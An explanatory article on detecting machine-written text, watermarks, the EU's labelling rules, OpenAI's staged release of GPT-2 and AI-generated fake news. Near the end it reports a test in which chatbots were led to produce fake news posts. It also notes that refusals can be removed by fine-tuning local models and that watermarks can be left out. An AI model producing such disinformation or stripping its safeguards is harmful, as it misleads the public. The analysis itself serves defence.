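Another method needs no extra training. A language model such as GPT-2 calculates the probability of a text, and the detector flags the text if the probability is above a threshold. This works because text that a model wrote by picking likely tokens tends to score higher than human writing. With this method, the largest GPT-2 recognised top-40 samples, in which each token is chosen from the 40 most likely, with 83 to 85% accuracy. This was less accurate than a detector based on word counts.

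Fine-tuning a language model as a detector worked best. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides and does not generate text. It recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy.

A detector's accuracy depends on how closely its training examples resemble the text it has to judge. A RoBERTa detector trained on top-40 samples from the largest GPT-2 got 99% right on other top-40 samples, but did no better than guessing on text sampled from the model's full vocabulary. Training on nucleus samples, the hardest kind to classify, largely solved this problem. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the largest model scored between 94% and 97% across all four model sizes and three sampling methods. Detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on a larger model's. One scored 99% on the smallest GPT-2 and 85% on the largest.

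Longer texts are easier to classify because they contain more evidence. Accuracy passed 90% at about 70 English words, which is shorter than most news reports but longer than many social media posts. A determined adversary can lower a detector's accuracy, but Solaiman and colleagues noted that most existing research assumed a limited adversary.

### Helping people look

Software can also show readers the evidence and let them judge for themselves. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that colours each word of a text by how highly a language model ranks it as a continuation of the words before. Words in the model's top 10 are green, those in the top 100 yellow, those in the top 1,000 red, and the rest purple. Human writing has red and purple words scattered through it, because people often choose unexpected words. GPT-2's unicorn story had no purple words after the prompt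 and very few red ones.

The researchers tested GLTR on 35 students in a university class on language processing. Each student had 90 seconds to decide which of five texts were real, then took a short tutorial and judged five more with GLTR's colour highlighting. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%.

The improvement is probably real, but the experiment makes the tool look slightly better than it is. Every student used the colours in the second round, so practice from the first may have raised their scores. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%, more than the students scored without the tool. Solaiman and colleagues add that the tool makes it easier to conclude that a text is probably machine-written than to be confident that it is not.

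One of the three machine-written texts came from Heliograf, the Washington Post's system for reporting local sports and election results. Without GLTR's colours, students took Heliograf's text for real 69% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-2's. The experiment scored this answer as a mistake, but Heliograf's reports were genuine news, so the answer would have been reasonable for a reader deciding whether to believe the story. Gehrmann and colleagues wrote that GLTR examines a text's statistical signature, not its content.

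### Whether the generator is the best detector

Zellers and colleagues turned Grover, their news-writing model, into a detector by fine-tuning it to label articles as written by a human or a machine. They trained it and several rivals on 5,000 articles of each kind, then tested them on 8,000 other articles.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on Grover 1.5B's articles | On Grover 355M's | On Grover 124M's |
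|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340M | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover | 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| Word-sequence classifier | 11M | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

Zellers and colleagues reported 92% accuracy for Grover and 73% for the best existing detectors. In their table, no rival scored above 70.1% on articles written by the largest Grover when judging one article at a time. Most detectors did better when they saw a real and a machine-written article with the same headline and other details, and had to pick the machine-written one. Much of the gap comes from size, since the largest Grover had over four times as many parameters as any rival. Grover beat GPT-2 by 9 points when both had 355 million parameters, and by less than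 4 when both had 124 million.

The researchers begin their explanation of Grover's advantage with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at every step. If the cut-off p is 0.96, a human writer will choose an excluded token about once in every 25 tokens. The chance that a human text of n tokens contains none of them is pⁿ, which is 1.7% for 100 tokens and about one in 700 million for 500. A long text without any such tokens is therefore almost certainly machine-written. But a detector can only identify their absence if it calculates nearly the same probabilities as the generator. Grover was likely to do so because the researchers built the detector from a copy of the generator saved seven-eighths of the way through its training.

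OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa consistently detected GPT-2's text better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of similar size, even though its architecture and tokenizer differ from GPT-2's. They propose that using the context on both sides of a word helps detection, but this can't be the whole explanation, because BERT does the same and did worse than Grover. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) also treats results with RoBERTa as contradicting the claim for Grover.

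A detector seems to benefit from resembling the generator, but it doesn't have to be the same model. Grover recognised the largest GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy after training only on articles from Grover models. Neither team tested RoBERTa on Grover's articles, which would have been the obvious way to settle whether resemblance helps.

### Why 95% accuracy is too low

In most of these tests, half the texts were machine-written. When machine-written articles are rare, a detector with the same accuracy produces mostly false alarms.

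Suppose that 1% of a million articles are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written articles. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human ones, which is 49,500. Only 16% of its flags are right, and a platform that removed everything flagged would delete five human-written articles for every machine-written one. The general formula is

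share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of texts that are machine-written (the base rate), r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate).

| Share of texts that are machine-written | Flags that are right, detector 95% accurate | 99.9% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
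| 1% | 16% | 91% | 99% |
| 9% | 65% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 24% | 86% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate. The table shows why, at least when machine-written text is as rare as it was then. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it judged its 95%-accurate detector too inaccurate to use without human judgment and other evidence.

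Machine-written text is now much more common. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector labelled 9% of 186,000 articles, published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, as partly or fully AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Each flag is more reliable when more text is machine-written, but this does not protect human writers much. If 24% of texts were machine-written, the 95% detector would still wrongly flag 38,000 of every million texts.

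### Detectors since ChatGPT

OpenAI released a new detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If 1% of the texts checked were AI-written, fewer than 3% of those flagged would have been AI-written. The detector was also very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

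Detectors have since improved greatly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general language models that had no special training for the task. The models were given a text and asked to judge who had written it. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. If 1% of texts were AI-written, about 99% of Gemini's flags would be right.

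The team included employees of Pangram and of Google DeepMind, the makers of these two detectors. The false positive rates are also inexact, because a detector that makes no mistakes on 9,687 texts could still have a true rate of about 0.03%. Newer text may be harder to classify. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, though some may have been AI-written, since nobody verified who wrote them. If all these flags were mistakes, the share of Gemini's flags that are correct would fall to about 66% when 1% of articles are AI-written.

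Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave higher AI scores to GPT-6.1 Sol's stories than to Claude's, so neither result supports the idea that a model is best at recognising its own writing.

Text that a person and a model produced together is still difficult to classify. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, the leading general models classified the prose correctly only 77 to 81% of the time. Some of those edits were tiny, so the errors partly reflect disagreement about what counts as AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a positive. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident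 verdicts.

Detector performance also varies by language. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, a detector that compares the probabilities from two language models, caught only 15% of AI-written text in a test in languages other than English. They corrected for such errors when estimating how much of the web is AI-written. The simplest correction of this type estimates the true share as (s − f) / (r − f), where s is the share of pages the detector flags, r is the share of machine-written pages it catches, and f is the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags. If a detector with r = 95% and f = 5% flags 10% of pages, about 5.6% of all the pages are machine-written. This works for a large collection, but an editor can't use it to find which flagged pages are mistakes.

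In 2019, OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew. So far, unedited text from the leading models has instead become easier to detect. Better detectors are one reason, and the models' style is probably another. GPT-2 imitated whatever kind of page the prompt resembled, while today's assistants tend to repeat certain words and sentence patterns. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y".

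### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the developer builds into a model's text so that a program can recognise the text later. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and normally a random number decides between them. With a watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine the choice. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

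Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted, in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The model draws several candidates for the next token and scores each one with the watermarking key. A knockout tournament then selects the token, with the higher-scoring candidate winning each match. To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them. The average is higher than usual if the text has the watermark.

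A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. In a simplified example, the key favours half of all words, and watermarking raises their share of the text from 50% to 60%. A watermarked passage of 25 words would contain about 15 favoured words instead of 12 or 13, a difference that chance often produces. A passage of 400 words would contain about 240 instead of 200, which would happen by chance in fewer than one text in 20,000. The watermark is also weaker where the model has little choice of words, such as in computer code or after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

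Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. OpenAI had also built a watermark but chose not to release it that year. Nemecek and colleagues write that this was partly because, at OpenAI's scale, even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag a great many texts. In October 2026 OpenAI changed course and introduced a watermark called textGrain. It covers eligible users in the European Union, and business customers elsewhere can opt in (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detection catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives. At those rates, if 1% of all passages checked were watermarked, fewer than half of the flagged passages would be watermarked. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text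 provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

Anthropic now watermarks its current Claude models and many older ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers. Outsiders can't yet check the companies' claims properly. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm Claude's watermark without the key. Ten initial tests found no sign of it. A redesigned test found a suggestive pattern, but the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

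A watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's model processed a text, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a person wrote it, because the passage may be short or heavily edited, or may come from a model that doesn't add a watermark. Anyone who runs a downloadable model controls how it picks its tokens and can leave the watermark out. Icard and colleagues found signs that a pro-Russian campaign was using downloadable models.

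### The European Union's rules

Companies are adding watermarks now largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the requirement applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that day, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. Both dates have now passed. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

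Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that checks its AI-written reports therefore doesn't have to label them. A covert propaganda site that publishes unchecked AI text without a label would be breaking the law, but readers could not use the missing label to distinguish its articles from the newspaper's.

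### Machine-written and false are different things

In 2019, a newspaper article written by GPT-2 would have been suspicious for that reason alone, but AI-written articles no longer are. Russell and colleagues found AI use especially common in weather reports and small local papers. They checked by hand 200 articles that had been flagged as AI-generated, and only 7 disclosed the use of AI. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims, so machine authorship is a good reason to check an article, though it does not show that anyone meant to deceive.

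Even a perfect detector of machine writing would be a poor detector of fake news. If one in a hundred AI-written articles were deliberately false, 99% of the articles it flagged would not be. It would also miss every fake story that a person wrote. Watermarks have the same limitation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry Claude's mark because its human writer used Claude to tidy it up.

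Platforms that want to stop covert campaigns look for signs of deception in the accounts instead, using the kinds of metadata Solaiman and colleagues described. Academic research on automated accounts has also used time zones, device information and patterns of deleted posts. These signals can reveal that one organisation runs fifty supposedly unrelated accounts, which is deceptive whether their posts are true or false. They also give a platform firmer grounds for removing the accounts than a statistical judgment about their prose would.

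Text detectors can still help by showing which accounts or sites to investigate. When the Middlebury researchers tested Grover on output from their extremist versions of GPT-2, it missed most of the machine-written texts but almost never flagged a human one. They argued that flags on even 1 or 2% of a network's posts are reason to suspect a language model. For example, a detector that wrongly flags one human text in a thousand should flag about one of a site's 1,000 articles if people wrote them all, so 20 flags would be very hard to explain by chance.

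## Holding the model back: the staged release and its critics

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps over nearly nine months, from the smallest version to the largest.

| Date in 2019 | Model | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124M | 8% | The technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355M | 23% | Samples of text from all four models |
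| August | 774M | 50% | A report on the first six months and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5B | 100% | A detector and an updated report |

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision publicly again in six months and did not give this schedule. In a May update, it introduced the term "staged release" for publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects between steps. It also began sharing the two largest models privately with outside researchers. By August it had four research partners: the Cornell and Middlebury teams, a University of Oregon group looking for biases in GPT-2, and a University of Texas at Austin group testing whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model on a particular subject.

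Before releasing the 355M model, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, how soon others might publish a copy, and whether anyone was misusing the smallest model. It judged the 355M model much less risky than the largest and thought many groups could already train something similar. In August, OpenAI added that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could still change its plans, but it set no threshold for misuse.

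By November, OpenAI had little reason left to withhold the largest GPT-2 model. Readers had found its text only marginally more credible than the 774M model's, and other groups had published larger models since August. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

### The argument for waiting

OpenAI's case for withholding the largest model had four premises:

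1. People could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.
2. Only a limited number of organisations could build and publish a copy soon.
3. A delay would give AI researchers and others time to discuss the implications and prepare.
4. AI researchers will eventually need norms about what to publish, as biologists and computer security researchers already do, and an early case would help to develop them.

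OpenAI did not expect to stop the technology. It acknowledged in its announcement that the methods behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that controlling them would slow the whole field.

The point about norms would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Jack Clark argued that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most kinds of work, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research. AI had no such examples of its own, he said, so OpenAI was creating one.

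This made the decision hard to prove wrong, because withholding even a harmless GPT-2 would have served as practice. But OpenAI had said it was withholding the model because of the danger of misuse, and people who think that warning was false may ignore the next one. Even sympathetic observers had mixed opinions of the exercise. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought it did little good because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later projects.

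### Whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted that programs which write realistic text pose some risk to society. In a February 2019 post that Zeus News reprinted, Lipton recalled training neural networks in 2015 to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But Lipton objected that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might produce within a month or two, so withholding it would achieve nothing. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had anticipated this and only wanted to buy some time, Lipton replied that trying to address an objection is not the same as answering it convincingly.

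KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set aside whether GPT-2 could really produce unlimited text of human quality on a chosen theme, and concluded that an openly available model that could do so would be harmful. Much of the argument in 2019 was between people thinking about such a future model and people looking at the one OpenAI had built.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, complained that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of risks, with nothing resembling a rigorous risk assessment. This criticism was fair, and Clark eventually agreed with much of it. In a 2024 essay for the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark conceded that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to justify each misuse on its list. OpenAI had warned about impersonation, for example, without testing it. Clark thought the comparison of synthetic and real news articles had been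 more helpful, but those results came after the warning.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but declined to say whether OpenAI should have done so. He agreed with OpenAI that the question needed experts from several fields and a good knowledge of their history.

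People also disagreed about how well the public would adapt. In an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang argued that people would learn to distrust text, as they had learned to distrust edited photographs. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that false media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The experiments on readers give the reply some support, since nobody who doubted GPT-2's stories suggested that a machine had written them. General distrust also does harm, since people who suspect everything will reject accurate reports too.

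### The charge of seeking publicity

Lipton reports that Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 forum post, describes a similar charge, "publicity stunt", as the main reaction in the press and on Twitter, though it warns that both tend to amplify anger.

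OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement and let a few news organisations try the model. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* explains that the journalists had agreed to an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time. This is normal practice, but as a result many alarming reports appeared at once on 14 February. The Next Web thought an accurate headline would have been that OpenAI had improved a text generator.

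Lipton suspected both sides were partly right. OpenAI's staff often discussed the misuse of AI and may well have been alarmed by GPT-2's false articles. They also had a record of promoting immature work through their blog, and the timing of the press coverage looked planned.

OpenAI's motives don't determine whether withholding the model was wise. But the publicity may have increased the risk by drawing the attention of people who wanted to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI later found from monitoring online forums that talk of misuse had followed the press coverage.

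### Outside researchers and defenders

OpenAI had called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits for a repair that makes most users safer, and then publishes the details. EFF argued that the comparison failed for GPT-2 because there was no company to notify and no repair to wait for. It also argued that no fixed period of secrecy would reduce the risk, which would grow as powerful organisations built their own versions.

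The nearest equivalent to a repair would have been a reliable detector. OpenAI still did not have one by November 2019, so EFF was right about that. But OpenAI and its partners used the delay to study readers, extremist propaganda and detection, so EFF's claim that waiting could not help at all was too strong.

EFF also wanted academics to have the full model. It objected that journalists had used GPT-2 before independent researchers could, and that researchers could not study the model's dangers without running it. OpenAI later met part of this demand by giving its four partner institutions access, but it chose those partners itself, and other academics had to work with the smaller models.

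Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown University researchers who had recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Cohen reasoned that large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text. Zellers and colleagues had made the same argument when they introduced Grover, writing that defenders lose the best detector if the builders of a strong generator keep it private.

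OpenAI partly addressed this in May 2019 by publishing about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling method it had tested, including samples from the unreleased models. Researchers could train a detector on these samples without having the model. OpenAI's own best detector was not built on GPT-2 either. But the samples cover only the settings OpenAI chose. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model or sample from it differently, and defenders who also have the weights can prepare for this.

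The Grover team acted more cautiously than its argument implied. It initially withheld the larger versions of Grover, and the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the researchers worked, also adopted a staged release. Oren Etzioni, the institute's head, praised OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

EFF's broader worry was that research culture would suffer if a respected laboratory stopped publishing its models, because companies with commercial reasons for secrecy would feel free to do the same. Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months before GPT-2, and many researchers were already building on it. Shevlane, who made the staged release a case study in an Oxford doctoral thesis, likewise describes open sharing of code and models as a routine and expected part of AI research.

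### Copies of GPT-2

OpenAI's plan could provide extra time only until someone else published an equivalent model. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, came close to publishing one in June 2019. Leahy had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in about a week on specialised chips and announced that it would be public within weeks, but dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others.

The copy was much weaker than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2, and 202 on Penn Treebank, compared with about 37. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and blamed the gap on differences in the training setup. Leahy thought the copy was probably less dangerous as it stood than even the smallest GPT-2, but that someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

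The training code was public, but Leahy decided not to publish the weights, mainly to set a precedent. Leahy had come to believe that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that they needed to be able to trust each other's caution before then. If a student could immediately undo a laboratory's decision to withhold a model, laboratories would have little reason to withhold one. A year later, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, which set out to publish open models similar to GPT-3.

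When OpenAI released the 774M model in August, it reported that nobody had yet published a model the size of the largest GPT-2, but it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers had followed OpenAI's example, including Hugging Face, which withheld a large conversational model, and the start-up AI21 Labs, which released only a 345M version of its text generator.

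Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their full-size copy within days. Lipton's estimate of a month or two was too short for a public copy, though it may have been about right for private ones. OpenAI delayed public access to a model of that size by at most about six months, even though it withheld its own weights for almost nine. For about the last ten weeks of those nine months, anyone could download the copy from Brown.

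In the 2024 essay, Clark suspected that several groups had built and published models of GPT-2's class, including Salesforce's CTRL, because OpenAI had broken a norm by delaying the release and they wanted to correct for it or to "prove us wrong". Clark was guessing at their motives. Even if the guess is correct, the copies could not have made GPT-2 available sooner than an immediate release would have. The downside would be that the delay led more groups to learn how to train large language models.

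Falling costs would have ended the delay anyway. Clark compared a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019 with a rough 2024 figure of $250, doubling both to be safe. By that comparison, training a model like GPT-2 became 200 times cheaper in five years, or nearly three times cheaper each year. If the decline was steady, the cost fell by more than half during the staged release. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so cheap so quickly.

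### What OpenAI could see of misuse

OpenAI monitored people who might misuse GPT-2 throughout the release. Solaiman and colleagues sorted them into three tiers. People in the lowest tier have little skill or money and may be ideologically motivated or merely curious. Those in the middle tier have moderate programming skills and could build a working product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consists of "advanced persistent threats", well-funded groups that have long-term aims and often work for a state.

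The first two groups tend to talk in public, so OpenAI watched forums where people organise abuse and disinformation. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly soon after the February headlines and less by the May release. The participants showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, but no working malicious tools and no large-scale misuse.

State-backed groups do not plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups were much harder to monitor, and added that several governments were experimenting with GPT-2 and similar models. The groups most capable of running an influence operation were therefore the hardest for OpenAI to observe.

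A simple calculation shows how little an empty search can prove. Suppose that before OpenAI began monitoring, there was a 50% chance that someone was seriously misusing GPT-2. If such misuse had a 90% chance of leaving visible evidence, then finding none would reduce the 50% to about 9%. But if the chance of visible evidence were only 30%, which seems generous for a state's intelligence service, the probability would fall only to 41%:

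(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

Here 0.7 is the chance of seeing nothing if there is misuse, and 1 is the chance of seeing nothing if there is none.

Monitoring was even less informative about whether the delay had worked. OpenAI would have found nothing between February and November whether withholding the largest model had prevented serious misuse or the model had never been useful to propagandists. More searching during those months could not have separated the two explanations, because there was no comparison case in which OpenAI had published everything in February.

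The period after November 2019 is a better test, because anyone could run the largest model. In May 2020, OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that its staff had seen fewer attempts to experiment since the spring of 2019, and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations that might benefit from a language model. Withholding the model could no longer have been preventing misuse, and the available detectors were not good enough to have stopped a determined group. This suggests that GPT-2 wasn't very useful for such work, at least in the operations that analysts could observe.

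Clark later explained that OpenAI had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few malicious groups had comparable skills, and misuse became common only when companies put much better models behind interfaces anyone could use.

### Access through an account

In June 2020, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users through an application programming interface (API) instead of publishing the model's weights. The user's software sends a prompt to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back the text, so the weights stay with the company.

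Unlike staged release, this arrangement lets OpenAI act after a model is in use. A published file can't be recalled, but a company that runs the model can limit how much text each customer generates, look for suspicious requests, change the model and close accounts. At the launch, OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support. OpenAI and other providers have since banned accounts belonging to influence operations. Musser's cost estimates suggest that such monitoring can strongly deter propagandists if their only alternative is human writers.

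In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model as large as GPT-3. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) described it as an open alternative to OpenAI's closely guarded model. Meta gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it, but published smaller ones for anyone to download. It took two years for researchers to be able to obtain a model of GPT-3's size, compared with six months for one of GPT-2's size. Replication is slower when training costs millions of dollars, so withholding a large model probably delays others for longer than withholding a small one.

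OpenAI also began to withhold more. For GPT-2, it described the design in a technical paper but kept back the weights, the training code and the dataset. Its 98-page report on GPT-4 in 2023 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes the report's two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. EFF had warned in 2019 that commercial laboratories would come to see this kind of secrecy as acceptable, but competition might have led OpenAI to it even without GPT-2's example.

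### Refusals and their limits

GPT-2 could not refuse requests. Developers now train models to refuse some requests, and their usage rules forbid deceptive political content. But Williams and colleagues found that models from 2019 to 2024 seldom refused to help with election disinformation, and a test in August 2026 suggests that safeguards in consumer products are still easy to bypass.

CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom with a fact-checking team, published a test of four AI chatbots on 3 August. According to PCWPlus' *Egyetlen AI chatboton kívül egyiknek sincs különösebb problémája az álhírgyártással*, the testers made up eight claims, including that the German chancellor had resigned and that there had been election fraud. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI for images presenting these claims as social media posts from real news organisations. All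 but Meta AI failed the test. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, reported that ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate.

Despite Sood's headline, the images imitated posts rather than full articles, so the test provides little evidence about whether the chatbots would write a long false report. It concerns imitating the look of a newspaper that readers already trust, which GPT-2 could not do at all. Eight claims are enough to show that the safeguards can fail, but too few for a reliable estimate of how often they do.

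Chatbots did better when the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how they handle existing propaganda. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. They were less likely than search engines to pass the claims on uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. These findings are compatible with CORRECTIV's, because a chatbot can correct a false claim for someone who asks about it and still help someone else present it as news.

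Refusals and account bans do not restrain people who run a model on their own computers, because they have no account to lose and can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. By June 2024, as Willison noted, much larger models than GPT-2 were openly available. OpenAI itself returned to publishing weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to see how much it could help with biological and cyber attacks. They did not run a similar test for false news. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards before release. That risk had helped to keep GPT-2 back, but OpenAI now left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

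### How the people involved judged it later

Clark's 2024 essay is the most detailed reassessment by someone who took part. Clark wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use so far, low-grade content that people publish to make money, was not on the list. Clark had become wary of using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, particularly policies that give governments powers they may never give back. Clark still thought the 2019 announcement was right to recommend that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

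OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's treatment of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". According to the post, OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated weak systems with great care as practice for that moment. By 2025, it expected gradual progress, in which a developer learns about safety by releasing systems and watching how people use them.

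Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He replied that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He argued that OpenAI had released the model gradually and shared lessons at each step, which made the release "100% consistent" with the company's current approach.

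The documents from 2019 support parts of both accounts. As Brundage said, the February announcement gave near-term misuse as the reason for the decision and did not mention a sudden jump. But Clark described the release that August as practice for artificial general intelligence, which fits OpenAI's later version. Brundage's "100%" is also too high, because the plan for a gradual release did not appear until the May update.

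Brundage was more concerned about the standard of proof. Brundage thought the 2025 post seemed to treat worries as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from releases works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, because experience with one model may not apply to a very different successor. OpenAI had been able to compare four GPT-2 models of the same design, trained on the same data.

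In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned against concluding only that OpenAI had looked silly in 2019. Mowshowitz thought it essential to understand exactly why the decision to hold GPT-2 back had been a mistake. If the mistake was to expect too much of one weak model, developers can learn little from it about how to treat a strong one.

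## Fake news written by language models since 2023

ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use in November 2022. Since then, investigators have found advertising sites, imitation newspapers and real publications running deceptive text that language models wrote or polished. They have also found chatbots repeating planted stories. Many of the articles are copied, slanted or just dull, and the main deception is often about who published them.

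### Websites made for advertising income

In early 2024, the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began to see news sites he had never heard of in his Google Alerts, which are emails that list new web pages on a chosen subject. He looked into the sites and found that their journalists did not exist. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that by July 2026 more than 15,000 such sites had turned up in French, with thousands more worldwide.

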